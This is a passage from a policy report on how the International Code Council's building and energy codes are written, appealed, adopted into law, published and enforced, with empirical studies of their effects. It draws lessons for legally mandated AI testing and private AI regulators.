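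The current federal government also supports the affordability argument. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Analysis Finds Proposed International Building Codes Would Cost Americans* (2026) puts the cost of adopting the 2024 energy code nationwide at $9.2 billion a year.

### What the 2020 appeals removed

Builders and gas utilities appealed 25 of the approved measures. The appeals on specific requirements were more successful than the challenge to the vote. In September 2020 the ICC's Board dropped two changes, one of them on water heaters, because they conflicted with federal law, according to NAHB (2020). A state that adopted them could have faced a lawsuit, because federal law generally bars states from setting stricter efficiency standards for appliances it covers.

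In October the Board removed two more requirements, according to ICC's *2019 Group B Code Cycle Appeals Concluded*. One would have made new homes "electric-ready" by requiring an outlet beside each gas appliance, so the owner could later switch to an electric one. The other would have required wiring for electric car chargers. Gas and building groups had argued that neither saves energy, so neither belongs in an energy efficiency code. This was a reasonable reading of the code's purpose at the time, but it also suited the gas utilities, whose future sales depend on people keeping their gas appliances.

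The Board rejected the challenge to the voters and to the twenty proposals. NAHB had weakened its case by conceding that the ICC had followed "the letter" of its rules. Three of the proposals were still dropped because they dealt with water heaters, electric-ready wiring or car chargers. The other 17 remained, so the cities kept most of what they had won.

Government officials then lost their final vote on the energy code. The appeals board, whose three voting members included Anderson, found no clear violation of procedure. But in the ICC's *Appeals Board Report on the Impact of Online Voting* (2020), it suggested turning the energy code into a "standard", which the ICC develops without a final government vote. It reasoned that energy efficiency is technical and needs longer debate. NAHB says it didn't ask for this, and Anderson says the idea came from another member. But when the suggestion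 reached the ICC's committee on long-term code development, NAHB's Drumheller moved to support it, and the motion passed 8–6. So besides the builders' reserved seats on the code committees, NAHB had people on the bodies that validated the vote, heard the appeal and recommended the new rules.

### A new process for the energy code

The ICC asked for comments over Christmas and New Year. Three-quarters of the written responses opposed ending the vote, and builders sent just over half of the responses in favour. The Board went ahead in March 2021, a month after the ICC had assured Congress that builders did not control its process, because government officials "have the final vote on any proposed code change".

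ICC's *Leading the Way to Energy Efficiency* sets out the new arrangement, in which the Board appoints one committee for homes and another for commercial buildings. Government regulators get the chair and a third of the seats, the most any interest category can hold. Each edition must save more energy than the last. The arrangement also had a drawback for builders, because no organisation has reserved seats on these committees. Builders kept their guaranteed seats on the residential code, according to Green Building Advisor's *Code Writers Adopt New Rules*.

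Capping an interest at one-third of the seats does not remove its power to block changes. If a committee of 30 needs two-thirds to approve a change, an interest with ten seats needs only one ally to stop it. The builders needed two allies when they had four of 11 votes under simple majority.

The change's effect on efficiency is disputed. The ICC expected the 2024 code, the first produced after the change, to improve efficiency by about 6.5% in homes and 10% in commercial buildings. The expected gain for homes was far larger than those from the 2015 and 2018 editions. A practitioner writing in Building Enclosure complained of little improvement in efficiency and less participation by code officials. The committees did approve much of what the voters had wanted in 2019, including wiring for electric appliances and car chargers.

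### Electric-ready homes, again

The committees had reason to think they could include electrification measures, because an ICC staff memo of February 2022 had concluded that such measures were within the code's scope, according to S&P Global. As the draft neared completion, five groups, not including NAHB, filed nine appeals: the gas utilities' two associations, the makers of heating and cooling equipment, a joint group of commercial and apartment building owners, and the ICC's own Region VI.

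According to NEEP, an energy-efficiency organisation, the ICC's appeals board held three days of hearings and advised rejecting all nine appeals because the groups had not shown a serious breach of procedure. On 18 March 2024 the Board of Directors overruled the appeals board. The directors voted 13–5 to move heat pump provisions from the main code to appendices, 10–7 to do the same for car charging, and 12–5 for a package that included electric-ready and solar-ready wiring (ICC, 2024). The appendices have no effect unless a state or city adopts them. The directors denied the gas associations' appeals, but only because their other decisions had already given the associations what they asked for.

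The Board based its decision on the scope and intent it wrote in 2021. This text defines the main code as minimum requirements for energy efficiency and says the code "may include" optional appendices on cutting greenhouse gases. The Board took this to mean that measures to cut greenhouse gases could go only in appendices. The wording allows that reading but doesn't require it, and the ICC's staff had told the committees otherwise two years earlier. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) objected that a two-hour hearing had undone three years of committee work and supermajority votes. AGA's *The ICC’s Board of Directors Made the Right Call* defended the decision as protecting the code's integrity as an efficiency resource.

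All 18 Board members are government officials elected by other officials, so companies did not outvote the public sector. The appeal gave industry groups a different and much smaller set of officials to persuade. If everyone had voted in 2019, these groups would have needed more than 400 of the 1,248 energy voters to stop a twice-rejected proposal. In 2024, ten Board votes moved the car-charging requirement to an appendix. Appeals can also come at the end of the process, when the other side has no further vote in which to reverse them.

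### Deciding what the code may cover

Since 2024 the Board has settled more of these questions in advance. In its draft scope for the 2027 code, the Board wrote that the code "is not intended to eliminate any fuel type" and made greenhouse gas measures optional (ICC, 2024). It has gone further for the 2030 code, publishing a draft scope in January 2026, receiving two comments, and reaffirming its plan that spring, according to the International Code Council.

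The plan splits the energy code into two versions, A and B, each with separate volumes for homes and commercial buildings. NBI's *The 2030 IECC* describes version A as much narrower than the 2024 and 2027 codes. Version A excludes energy storage, renewable energy, car charging and all "readiness" measures, while version B keeps most of the existing scope. NBI (2026) had asked the ICC to let the consensus committees decide the scope, since their members include people who use and enforce the code.

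The split may reduce the fighting, because a city that wants electric-ready homes can adopt version B and a state that doesn't can adopt version A. But a group can't add an electric-ready requirement to version A, however many committee seats or votes it has, unless the Board changes that version's scope.

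## How private rules become law

A state can require electric-ready homes regardless of what the ICC's Board decides, and it can remove anything the ICC included in its code. Courts have generally allowed both, but they have often objected when a legislature committed to adopting a private body's future rules.

### Adoption by reference

States, counties and municipalities adopt building codes, and most make only a few changes to the model text, according to the American Concrete Institute's *Understanding State and Local Code Adoption Processes*. When a state adopts a single statewide code, its cities may have little freedom to write their own, as Minneapolis found with its largest buildings.

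Most governments adopt a code by reference, citing it without reprinting it, and the code may cite other documents. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) explains that the 2018 edition of the ICC's main building code refers to standards from ASTM, a non-profit that writes technical standards for many industries. Philadelphia made those standards law when it adopted the code, so a builder there may need documents from two private organisations to find out what the law requires.

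Amendments can weaken or strengthen the model text. Minnesota relaxed the escape-window rule for some older basements, while California has stricter wildfire requirements than the ICC's voters would accept. Since most governments change little, a requirement is much more likely to become law if the ICC puts it in the main text. When the ICC's Board moves a requirement to an appendix, supporters have to win the argument again in each state.

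### Pennsylvania's accessibility rules

In 1999 Pennsylvania passed a statewide construction code act, which directed its Department of Labor & Industry to turn ICC codes into regulations. Junker and Hosack, two Pittsburgh attorneys, write that the legislature set up a Review and Advisory Council in 2008 to review each new edition. If the council found a provision unsuitable, the department had to leave it out and keep the previous edition's rule. The Pennsylvania Builders Association sued over the 2009 codes, arguing that the state had handed lawmaking to the ICC, but lost in 2010. The court reasoned that the department no longer adopted the codes "sight unseen", because the council could reject parts of them.

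Rules on access for people with disabilities bypassed the council. The act required the department to adopt the ICC's newest accessibility provisions by 31 December of the year they came out. An advisory board reviewed the 2021 provisions and had no concerns, but the department couldn't have changed the text even if the board had objected. The builders sued four days after the department adopted the provisions.

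In *Pennsylvania Builders Association v. Department of Labor & Industry* (2022), the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania struck down the requirement and permanently barred the department from enforcing it. The department told builders to follow the 2018 accessibility rules instead, according to PSATS's *Commonwealth Court Decision Enjoins Enforcement of 2021 UCC Accessibility Updates*.

Pennsylvania went back to older rules because nobody in its government had the power to reject the 2021 rules. The quality of the 2021 rules played no part in the ruling. Junker and Hosack expected the state to fix the missing power to reject rules by sending accessibility rules to the council too. They also warned that the ruling might have invalidated accessibility rules adopted from earlier editions.

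### Dated and automatic adoption

A legislature can cite a dated edition of a private code, which courts usually accept. It can also cite "the latest edition", intending every future edition to take effect automatically, but courts have been rejecting that approach for more than a century.

In an early case, *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Supreme Court of Kansas ruled that the legislature could not give its power to a private organisation, "however learned, wise and farsighted". Kansas law required all electrical wiring to follow the national electrical code, which private associations revised every two years. Prosecutors had charged theatre operators whose wiring was not in conduit or armoured cable, and the court threw out the charges. The judges imagined an owner who paid to comply, then learned that the organisation had met in Chicago or New Orleans and changed the rules. An owner who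 thought a rule oppressive could petition legislators, but not an unofficial conference of underwriters and electricians.

The Kansas judges wanted the legislature to copy any rule it wished to adopt into a bill and pass it. Other courts have been less strict. Washington's Supreme Court, in *State Ex Rel. Kirschner v. Urquhart*, read *Crawford* as forbidding only the adoption of future editions and saw no problem with citing an existing one. In Arkansas, Walker, an assistant attorney general, likewise advised that the state could adopt the 1988 Standard Building Code but that adopting its later editions in advance was "constitutionally suspect".

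The South Carolina Attorney General (1999) concluded that a proposal to adopt each new edition automatically one year after publication had the same defect as adopting it immediately. The phrase "latest edition" was acceptable on its own, because a court could read it as the latest edition when the law passed. That reading keeps the statute valid, but it ties the law to that edition even though the legislature may have meant to keep the rule current.

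The case that most closely resembles AI testing is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board*, which concerned injured workers. Pennsylvania allowed employers to have a doctor rate a worker's impairment using "the most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. The rating could reduce the worker's benefits from full to partial disability. The state set the consequences of the rating but let a private body decide how to measure impairment. The court struck down the whole scheme in June 2017 (Wickersham, 2017, *Special Workers' Compensation Alert*).

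Justice Baer (2017) dissented, denying that the statute gave the association any legislative authority. His view has some merit, since a method of measurement isn't obviously a law. But if a new edition rates the same injury lower, a worker can lose benefits, just as a change to the statute could cause. Similarly, if a private body made an AI test easier, models that would have failed the old test could pass.

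Legislators responded by naming a specific edition. According to LexisNexis' *Workers' Compensation Emerging Issues Analysis* (2017), 29 Pennsylvania legislators sponsored a bill to replace "most recent edition" with "the sixth edition", the edition Kansas already specified.

A law that names a specific edition of a code can become outdated. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Benefits and Challenges of a Timely Code Adoption Cycle* argues that a government without a regular adoption process ends up with static rules that don't respond to change. Some governments limit the delay by starting the adoption process whenever a new edition appears. The standards cited in a code can also become outdated. ASTM has replaced nine of ten standards cited in the 2018 building code, but the cited versions remain law wherever that code is in force.

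### Keeping a legal test current

A building code that is six years old remains mostly sound, because an escape window that was big enough in 2018 is still big enough. But a hacking test can lose its value in months. Suppose a legislature had required developers to run ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The test would still show that Astra was dangerous, but it couldn't show whether the next model was more dangerous, and the legislature would have to pass another law to replace the test.

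Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, acknowledge that detailed specifications give developers clear guidance but go out of date quickly and are hard to maintain centrally. They favour voluntary standards written by private organisations with broad participation. Because nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, it can change at any time without raising a question about delegation. Being optional is also its main weakness, which Mueller and Yoo count among the trade-offs.

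There are several ways to make a standard binding and still update it faster than a legislature could:

- **An agency adopts each edition.** NCOIL (2023), an organisation of state legislators who work on insurance, drafted a model law under which a state commission adopts the latest building codes through the state's administrative procedure. This normally means public notice and a chance to comment, so it is quicker than passing a statute but could still take months.
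- **An agency has a deadline.** Under a federal horseracing law, a private authority writes the rules and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has 60 days from publication to approve or reject each one. Sixty days would be tolerable for most changes to an AI test.
- **A public body can strike things out.** Pennsylvania's council works this way for most of its building code. Updates go through unless the council objects, which is fast, but the council must have people who can spot a bad change in time.

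A legislature could also put the duty and the acceptable level of harm in the statute and leave only the test method to an outside body. This would keep the political decision with elected officials. But it probably isn't enough, because Pennsylvania's law on injured workers had much the same structure. Someone in government would also need the power to reject a new version of the test.

A state must have real power to reject a privately written code. A plumbing organisation argued that California had to adopt a mechanical code the organisation had helped to publish. In *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com* (1997), the California Court of Appeal rejected this argument because accepting it would have given a private organisation a veto over state regulation.

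### Who may read and copy adopted codes

The Kansas judges also complained that an ordinary property owner had no practical way to find out what was in the electrical code. Peter Veeck had similar trouble in the 1990s. He ran a non-commercial website about north Texas and wanted to post the building codes of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. He couldn't easily find copies of several towns' codes, so he paid $72 for the model code that Anna and Savoy had adopted and posted it as their law. The publisher, Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI), was one of the regional organisations that later merged into the ICC. SBCCI told him to stop, and he lost in the district court and then before a panel of three appeal judges.

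In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc.* (2002), the full Fifth Circuit reversed an earlier ruling and held that a model code enters the public domain as the law of the places that enact it, although the organisation that wrote it keeps its copyright in the code as a model. Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI) had argued that private authors, unlike judges on a public salary, need copyright income to do the work. The court replied that private experts help to write all kinds of laws. Three law professors had taken credit for drafting a federal statute, and under SBCCI's theory they could probably have claimed copyright in it. The court considered the public the final author of a law, because lawmakers act on the public's behalf.

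In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could not claim copyright in the official annotations to its statutes. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "no one can own the law". The R Street Institute's *Public Laws, Private Paywalls* quotes him in arguing for free access to adopted codes. But the ruling concerned work by people acting for a legislature, so it left open whether a private organisation keeps the copyright in a text it wrote once a legislature adopts it.

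Later courts have mostly avoided that question by relying on fair use, an exception that permits some copying of works still under copyright. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a nonprofit could post standards that governments had incorporated into law. In 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, applied similar reasoning to UpCodes, a company that lets anyone with an account read adopted codes for free and charges for extras such as annotation and AI tools. The court refused to order UpCodes to take down ASTM's standards while the case continues, because it found that the company would probably win on fair use. It considered copying entire standards reasonable because the code had incorporated them in full.

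The judges were less sure about the harm to ASTM because they didn't know how much of its revenue came from standards incorporated into law. They accepted that the public could suffer if ASTM lost enough money to stop updating those standards. The delay in adoption may protect ASTM, because UpCodes posts the old editions that are still law, and professionals who want the current ones have to buy them. The ICC has less to lose, since code sales are a small part of its income. The Copyright Alliance objects in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with its actual purpose in copying.

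Open access is harder to reconcile with AI testing than with building codes. A builder can use a published code to build a better window, but a model that has seen the test questions in training may score higher without improving in any other way. If a legislature wrote a hacking test into law, including its questions, it would have to choose between letting developers read the law and keeping the test effective. It could reduce this conflict by publishing the test conditions and the threshold but leaving the questions with the evaluator. Developers would then know what the law required, although they would have to trust the evaluator to choose fair questions.

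### Federal limits on private regulators

The state courts applied their own constitutions, but a national AI regulator would face the private nondelegation doctrine, a federal rule that bars the government from giving a private body governmental power without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that set miners' wages and hours according to agreements negotiated by the largest producers and the miners, because it let companies regulate their competitors. In 1940 it accepted a revised law under which boards of producers only proposed prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. A safety standard that the largest AI developers wrote and smaller ones had to follow would look a lot like the 1936 scheme unless an agency could reject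 or change it.

The supervision doesn't have to be strict. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) involved a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission work out how much telecom firms must pay to subsidise service. Challengers said the agency rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court answered that it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". On that reasoning, a federal agency could probably satisfy the Constitution by approving an updated AI test within days, though such an approval would do little to catch a bad test.

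Enforcement raises harder problems than rule-writing. The horseracing law created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes rules on doping and track safety and punishes people who break them. At first the FTC could only check that the rules were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit found this limited oversight unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules. Congress took the wording from the statute behind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation.

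That amendment resolved the objection to the Authority's rule-writing, but courts still disagreed about its enforcement powers. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit objected that the Authority could investigate, search, issue subpoenas, fine people and go to court without the FTC's approval. The FTC could reverse a penalty later, but by then a trainer might already have served it or settled. The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC has enough control because it can review penalties and could make a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission first. In September 2026 both sides' petitions were before the Supreme Court, and the federal government was defending the law.

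FINRA faced a similar challenge when it tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process and Alpine disputed its constitutionality. *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, suggested that Alpine might revive a doctrine that courts and academics had treated as dead. The federal appeals court in Washington granted an injunction in July 2023. In November 2024 it concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, had reviewed the merits. One of the three judges would have gone further against FINRA, according to Libertarian Guide's *DC Circuit Finds Some FINRA Authority Violates Private Nondelegation Doctrine*. The ruling was preliminary and did not shut FINRA down, but an industry regulator gets most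 of its power from its ability to expel members.

### Frazier on a FINRA for AI

By September 2026, the Trump administration was considering a FINRA-style body for frontier AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The article supports the idea because AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. Morgan (2026) identifies the Constitution as the obstacle in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*.

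In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government knows less about AI than the developers do, its procedures are slow, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than a US agency. But he thinks advocates have overlooked how self-regulation has failed before and what the courts will allow. Legal Theory Blog reprints the paper's abstract in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

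In an article for the Cato Institute, Frazier argues that courts would demand close government supervision of a private AI regulator that could block a release, because its decisions might cost a company billions of dollars. If Congress supervised the body loosely, a private organisation would exercise public power without answering to the public, but tight supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that a private body was meant to avoid. Frazier calls this the "constitutional cure" threatening the case for self-regulation. Brokerage moved towards tight supervision when Congress, which had left the exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, gave the SEC much more power over their rules and penalties in 1975.

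Frazier proposes splitting the functions between private bodies and federal agencies. Private bodies could do research, write standards, run tests and audit developers. Decisions to force disclosure, punish a developer, suspend a model or shut a company out of the market would stay with a federal agency, or take effect only after a prompt and independent agency review. Congress would set deadlines for that review and decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. Frazier also proposes several specialised private bodies instead of one, each under an agency that knows the field. The cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum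 standard for all the evaluators.

The court rulings support the split between writing rules and enforcing them. They also suggest that the dilemma Frazier describes in general terms is less severe for test standards, because *Consumers' Research* allows an agency to approve a private body's proposals quickly. The dilemma is most severe when a regulator wants to stop a release immediately.

His case for several bodies is weaker. He admits that developers might choose the most lenient one, and relies on CAISI's minimum standard to stop the bodies from competing to lower their requirements. A general-purpose model would also have to satisfy several bodies, which could slow a process he wants to be fast. He argues that the government lacks AI expertise, yet he relies on the agencies' existing knowledge to hold the private bodies accountable. An agency's biologists may know which viruses to worry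 about but be unable to tell whether an evaluator gave the model enough time and tokens to reveal its capabilities.

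## Statistical studies of adoption and inspection

Economists have used insurance claims, fire records and energy bills to measure the effects of building codes. They have found large effects for codes designed to limit wildfire and hurricane damage, and smaller, disputed effects for energy codes. There is less research on inspection, partly because nobody can count the defects that builders avoid when they expect an inspector.

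### Houses on either side of a code change

Nobody can observe how a house built in 1998 would have fared in a fire under the 1994 rules, so a researcher can compare it with a house built in 1994 on the same street. If a wildfire reaches both, they face much the same wind, vegetation and fire crews, so these probably don't explain why one burns and the other survives.

The 1998 house might still do better because it is newer, or because builders everywhere had improved, so researchers also look at places where the code didn't change. Suppose fires destroy 40% of the older houses and 25% of the newer ones where the code changed, but 40% and 38% where it didn't. Newness then accounts for about two points of the 15-point improvement, and the code for the other 13. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that newness alone would have helped equally in both places.

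### Wildfires in California

After a 1991 fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people, California began to require fire-resistant roofs on new houses in high-risk areas. In 2008 it added rules for siding, vents, windows and decks. The rules were compulsory wherever the state provided the fire service. Elsewhere, local governments could reject the hazard maps that determined where the rules applied, though most accepted the maps or said their own rules were already as strong.

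Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, assembled records of 55,408 single-family houses in the path of 112 wildfires in five western states. The fires destroyed 39% of them. Among houses on the same street in the same fire, one built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a 40% reduction. In areas without wildfire codes, newer houses did only slightly better than older ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. After allowing for that difference, the estimated effect of the codes is 12 or 13 percentage points.

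Houses built under the code also protected their neighbours. A home's risk was about 2.5 percentage points lower if a house less than ten metres away was built under the code rather than before it. The age of houses more than 40 metres away made almost no difference, as one would expect if the benefit comes from stopping fire from spreading between buildings.

Much of the improvement came before 2008, in a period when the main change was to roofs. To earn the top rating, a roof material must resist a burning brand a foot square for 90 minutes in high wind without igniting. Houses built in the compulsory areas between 1998 and 2007 did 11 points better than older ones. This is decent evidence that the laboratory test is relevant to real fires, although rules on clearing vegetation changed in the same period.

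The economists also worked out where the code pays for itself. They put the full loss from a burned house at about $978,000, including its contents, temporary housing and cleanup. They estimated that about a third of owners would have taken the precautions without the code, so the precautions must cut the risk by more than the code's average effect. They put that reduction at about 19.5 percentage points, which saves an average of about $191,000 each time a fire reaches a house. Building to the code costs an extra $15,660, or roughly $870 a year over 40 years at 5% interest. The code breaks even if the probability of a fire reaching the house is about 0.45% a year, or once in 220 years. If the precautions also protect four close neighbours, the code breaks even at once in 370 years. In some California postcodes, a serious fire is expected every 50 years. Rebuilding the roof and walls of an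 existing house costs about $62,760, which is worth paying only in a few extremely dangerous places.

The main weakness is that the data contain few houses built after 2008 and few in areas without codes, so the estimates for both groups are imprecise. The one-third figure also comes from limited survey data. Some errors understate the code's effect, because owners of older houses had often replaced their roofs under the new rules. *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower 2026), the version published in the Journal of Political Economy, again reports a "remarkable" effect.

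Few states have followed California. Only three of 13 western states have statewide rules on both fire-resistant construction and cleared space around houses, according to Claims Journal's *Report Shows Gaps in Wildfire-Resistant Construction Requirements Across Western States* (2026). Stricter requirements based on California's also failed at the ICC's 2026 hearing, despite good evidence for them.

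### Hurricanes in Florida

Florida introduced a strict statewide code in 2001, after Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of claims to compare insured wind losses on houses built before and after the change. They credit the code with reducing losses by up to 72%, and estimate that each dollar of added construction cost prevents six dollars of damage and pays for itself in about eight years.

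The same economists give a lower figure of 53% in an article that the International Code Council reprinted. The higher figure also reflects the smaller number of claims from owners of newer houses. Including this is reasonable because owners whose roofs stay on have no roof damage to claim for.

The Florida data are coarser than the wildfire records. Baylis and Boomhower point out that the Florida study relied on postcode totals, grouped by decade of construction. Newer houses in a postcode might stand further from the shore, and their roofs have had less time to wear. They also note that a smaller study of several hundred houses in Hurricane Charley reached a conflicting result.

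The payback period depends on how many hurricanes hit and how strong they are. *Building for Disaster*, published by Brink News, reports that seven hurricanes hit Florida between 2001 and 2010, four of them category three or higher. Payback would have taken longer in a quieter decade. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done acknowledge in the article that they counted only property damage, so preventing deaths and injuries would add to the benefits.

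### The dispute over energy codes

A home's energy use depends heavily on who lives there. In *Are Building Codes Effective at Saving Energy?*, Jacobsen and Kotchen (2013) studied utility bills in Gainesville, Florida, where a stricter state energy code took effect in 2002. They compared about 2,200 homes built within three years of the change and found that those built after it used 4% less electricity and 6% less natural gas. The study was limited to one code change in one city, and the homes were still new. When Kotchen later studied more years of bills from the same homes, he found that the electricity savings had faded but the gas savings had lasted.

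When California introduced building energy codes in 1978, state officials predicted that they would cut energy use in typical buildings by at least 80%. In the working paper *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?*, Georgetown University economist Arik Levinson tested the codes' effect in three ways. He compared houses built under different standards, adjusting for their features and occupants; examined how their energy use responded to outdoor temperature; and compared the gap between old and new houses in California with the same gap in other states. He found no evidence that houses built under the codes used less electricity than older ones.

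At Levinson's request, Energy Innovation (2015) reviewed a draft of his study of California's building energy codes and called it inconclusive because it left out natural gas, the most common energy source in the state's buildings. The published version, *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?* (Levinson 2016), drew the milder conclusion that the codes saved much less energy than officials had forecast.

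A later study, *Residential building codes do save energy*, made a narrower comparison using hourly smart-meter readings from 158,112 California houses in 2012 and 2013. Houses built between 1980 and 1982 used 13% less electricity for cooling than houses built between 1975 and 1977. When the code was new, engineers had predicted about the same saving. All these houses were at least 30 years old by 2012, so newness can't explain the difference.

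These results can be reconciled. If cooling accounts for a fifth of a household's electricity, a 13% saving on cooling reduces the total by less than 3%, which an extra refrigerator could hide. The 1978 rules probably reduced cooling energy by about as much as their engineers expected, while the forecast of much larger savings in total energy use was wrong.

That should make people cautious about the numbers in the ICC's energy disputes. The estimated gains for each edition, such as 6.5% for homes in 2024, are model forecasts, and people may not save that much on their bills. Energy codes can still be worth having for other reasons. A buyer can't easily check the insulation inside a finished wall, and according to the American Economic Association's summary of Levinson's work, the codes reassure buyers that the builder hasn't cut corners.

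### How many places have current codes

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tracks which governments have adopted codes that protect buildings against floods, high winds, tornadoes and earthquakes. In the third quarter of 2025, 21% of jurisdictions, with 38% of the population, met its standard for a current hazard-resistant code, according to ASFPM's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released*. FEMA's *Building Code Adoption Tracking* reported much higher figures two quarters earlier, when 35% of hazard-prone jurisdictions and 55% of the population met the standard.

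Much of the drop probably comes from a change in which editions FEMA accepts, since cities and states almost certainly didn't repeal their codes in six months. FEMA counts only the two latest editions of the ICC's codes, so a town that keeps its code can lose its status when the ICC publishes a new edition. FEMA's *2023 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2023) still accepted the 2018 edition. By June 2025, FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025) required the 2021 or 2024 edition, with no weakening of the provisions for local hazards.

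The places that fail differ greatly. New York had the 2018 edition and was preparing to adopt the 2024 edition. FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking* (2025) for the western region lists Nevada with no general statewide code and American Samoa with a code from 1964. FEMA cautions that a community built to the 2015 edition isn't suddenly unprepared.

FEMA estimated in 2020 that the International Code Council's codes had prevented $27 billion in losses since 2000. In *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020), the National Association of Home Builders accepted that the codes work, but noted that buildings that follow any edition since 2000 suffer much less damage than those built to older codes or none. It argued that the newest edition could add a lot of cost for little benefit in places with few hazards.

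The wildfire and hurricane studies are consistent with this argument because both measured the effect of changing from weak rules to strict ones after a disaster, a much larger change than an ordinary three-year update. Moving from a 1964 code to a modern one probably brings far more benefit than moving from the 2018 code to the 2024 one, but FEMA's single percentage counts places with either old code as lacking a current code.

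### What codes cost

To measure what a building code costs, we have to estimate what builders would do without one. Potter (2026), in *How Do Building Codes Affect the Price of Housing?*, argues that builders would still have to meet requirements set by insurers and mortgage lenders. This is plausible, given that fire insurers wrote the first American model code. If so, adding up the price of everything a code requires overstates its cost.

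Most researchers avoid the problem by comparing one edition of a code with an earlier one. Potter considers the reports from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) the most thorough of these comparisons, though "probably somewhat biased". Since 2009, NAHB has priced the changes in each residential code for several identical houses in different regions, because a rule on snow loads costs nothing in Florida. It estimated that larger footings and new duct seams in the 2015 edition each added a few hundred dollars in some houses, while other changes made construction cheaper.

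FloorDaily's *Regulations Account for 26.4% of Average Home Cost* reports a much larger NAHB estimate, that regulation of all kinds adds $131,734 to the average new home, up from $93,870 in 2021. Nearly $85,000 of this arises during construction, and a decade of code changes accounts for almost half of that, according to EC&M's *Assessing the Link Between Building Codes and Housing Costs*. That would put code changes at around $40,000, or 8% of the price.

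NAHB's (2026) dollar estimate of how much regulation adds to the price of a new home is weaker evidence than the edition-by-edition reports. NAHB estimated regulation's share of the price from survey answers and industry averages, then multiplied it by the average price of a new home. The dollar figure therefore rises with house prices even if the share stays the same. Between 2021 and 2026 the share grew from 23.8% to 26.4%, so most of the 40% rise in the dollar figure came from house prices.

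Independent estimates vary too. Listokin and Hattis reviewed older research in *Building Codes and Housing* and found that the more rigorous studies put the effect of codes on housing costs at 5% or less. California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, summarises a newer study of a standard 30-unit apartment building. The study priced 49 components in the largest city of each state, holding wages and prices at 2024 levels. Sixteen code revisions between 2012 and 2021 added 9.9%, or about $13,000 per apartment. This design isolates the effect of the codes well, but one building type can't represent all housing.

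Only part of this money pays for protection against disasters. NPR reports that most provisions for floods and other hazards add 1% or 2% to construction costs. Higher construction costs also don't always raise house prices by the same amount. Potter and Syverson found that building costs have never explained much of the variation in US house prices. Where land is scarce, a landowner may absorb some of the cost by accepting less for the plot, while buyers are more likely to pay it in cheaper places.

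### What inspection adds

Adoption doesn't guarantee that builders follow the code. The US Department of Energy has sent field teams into new single-family homes in several states to check the items that most affect energy use, such as insulation, windows, air leaks and lighting. The teams aim for at least 63 observations of each item in every state they study. They visit each house only once, when some items are hidden or not yet installed, so the researchers combine observations from many houses to estimate a state's typical energy use.

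The teams found many individual failures, including leaky ducts and badly installed wall insulation. In several states, though, the average home performed at least as well as the code required, because some builders exceeded the minimum. An average is good enough for judging a state's energy use but would be a poor way to judge escape windows, since an extra-large window in one house doesn't help a family trapped in another. The studies' main weakness is that the teams needed builders' permission to enter, and a builder whose work was poor could refuse.

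In the 1990s, Raymond Burby, Peter May and their colleagues surveyed city and county building officials about their staffing, their approach to enforcement and how well builders complied. Some departments enforced the rules strictly, while others took what the researchers called a facilitative approach, explaining the rules and helping builders solve problems. The researchers found better compliance where departments had enough skilled staff and combined enforcement with help. Strictness didn't make up for a shortage of competent inspectors. But the compliance data came largely from the officials themselves, who might not know about defects they had missed and had little reason to report the ones they did know about.

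Insurers have their own way of judging departments. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, runs the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule. It awards up to 100 points:

| Area | Points | Examples of what ISO examines |
|---|---|---|
| Administration of codes | 54 | Editions adopted, local amendments, staff training and certification |
| Plan review | 23 | Number and experience of reviewers, detail of reviews |
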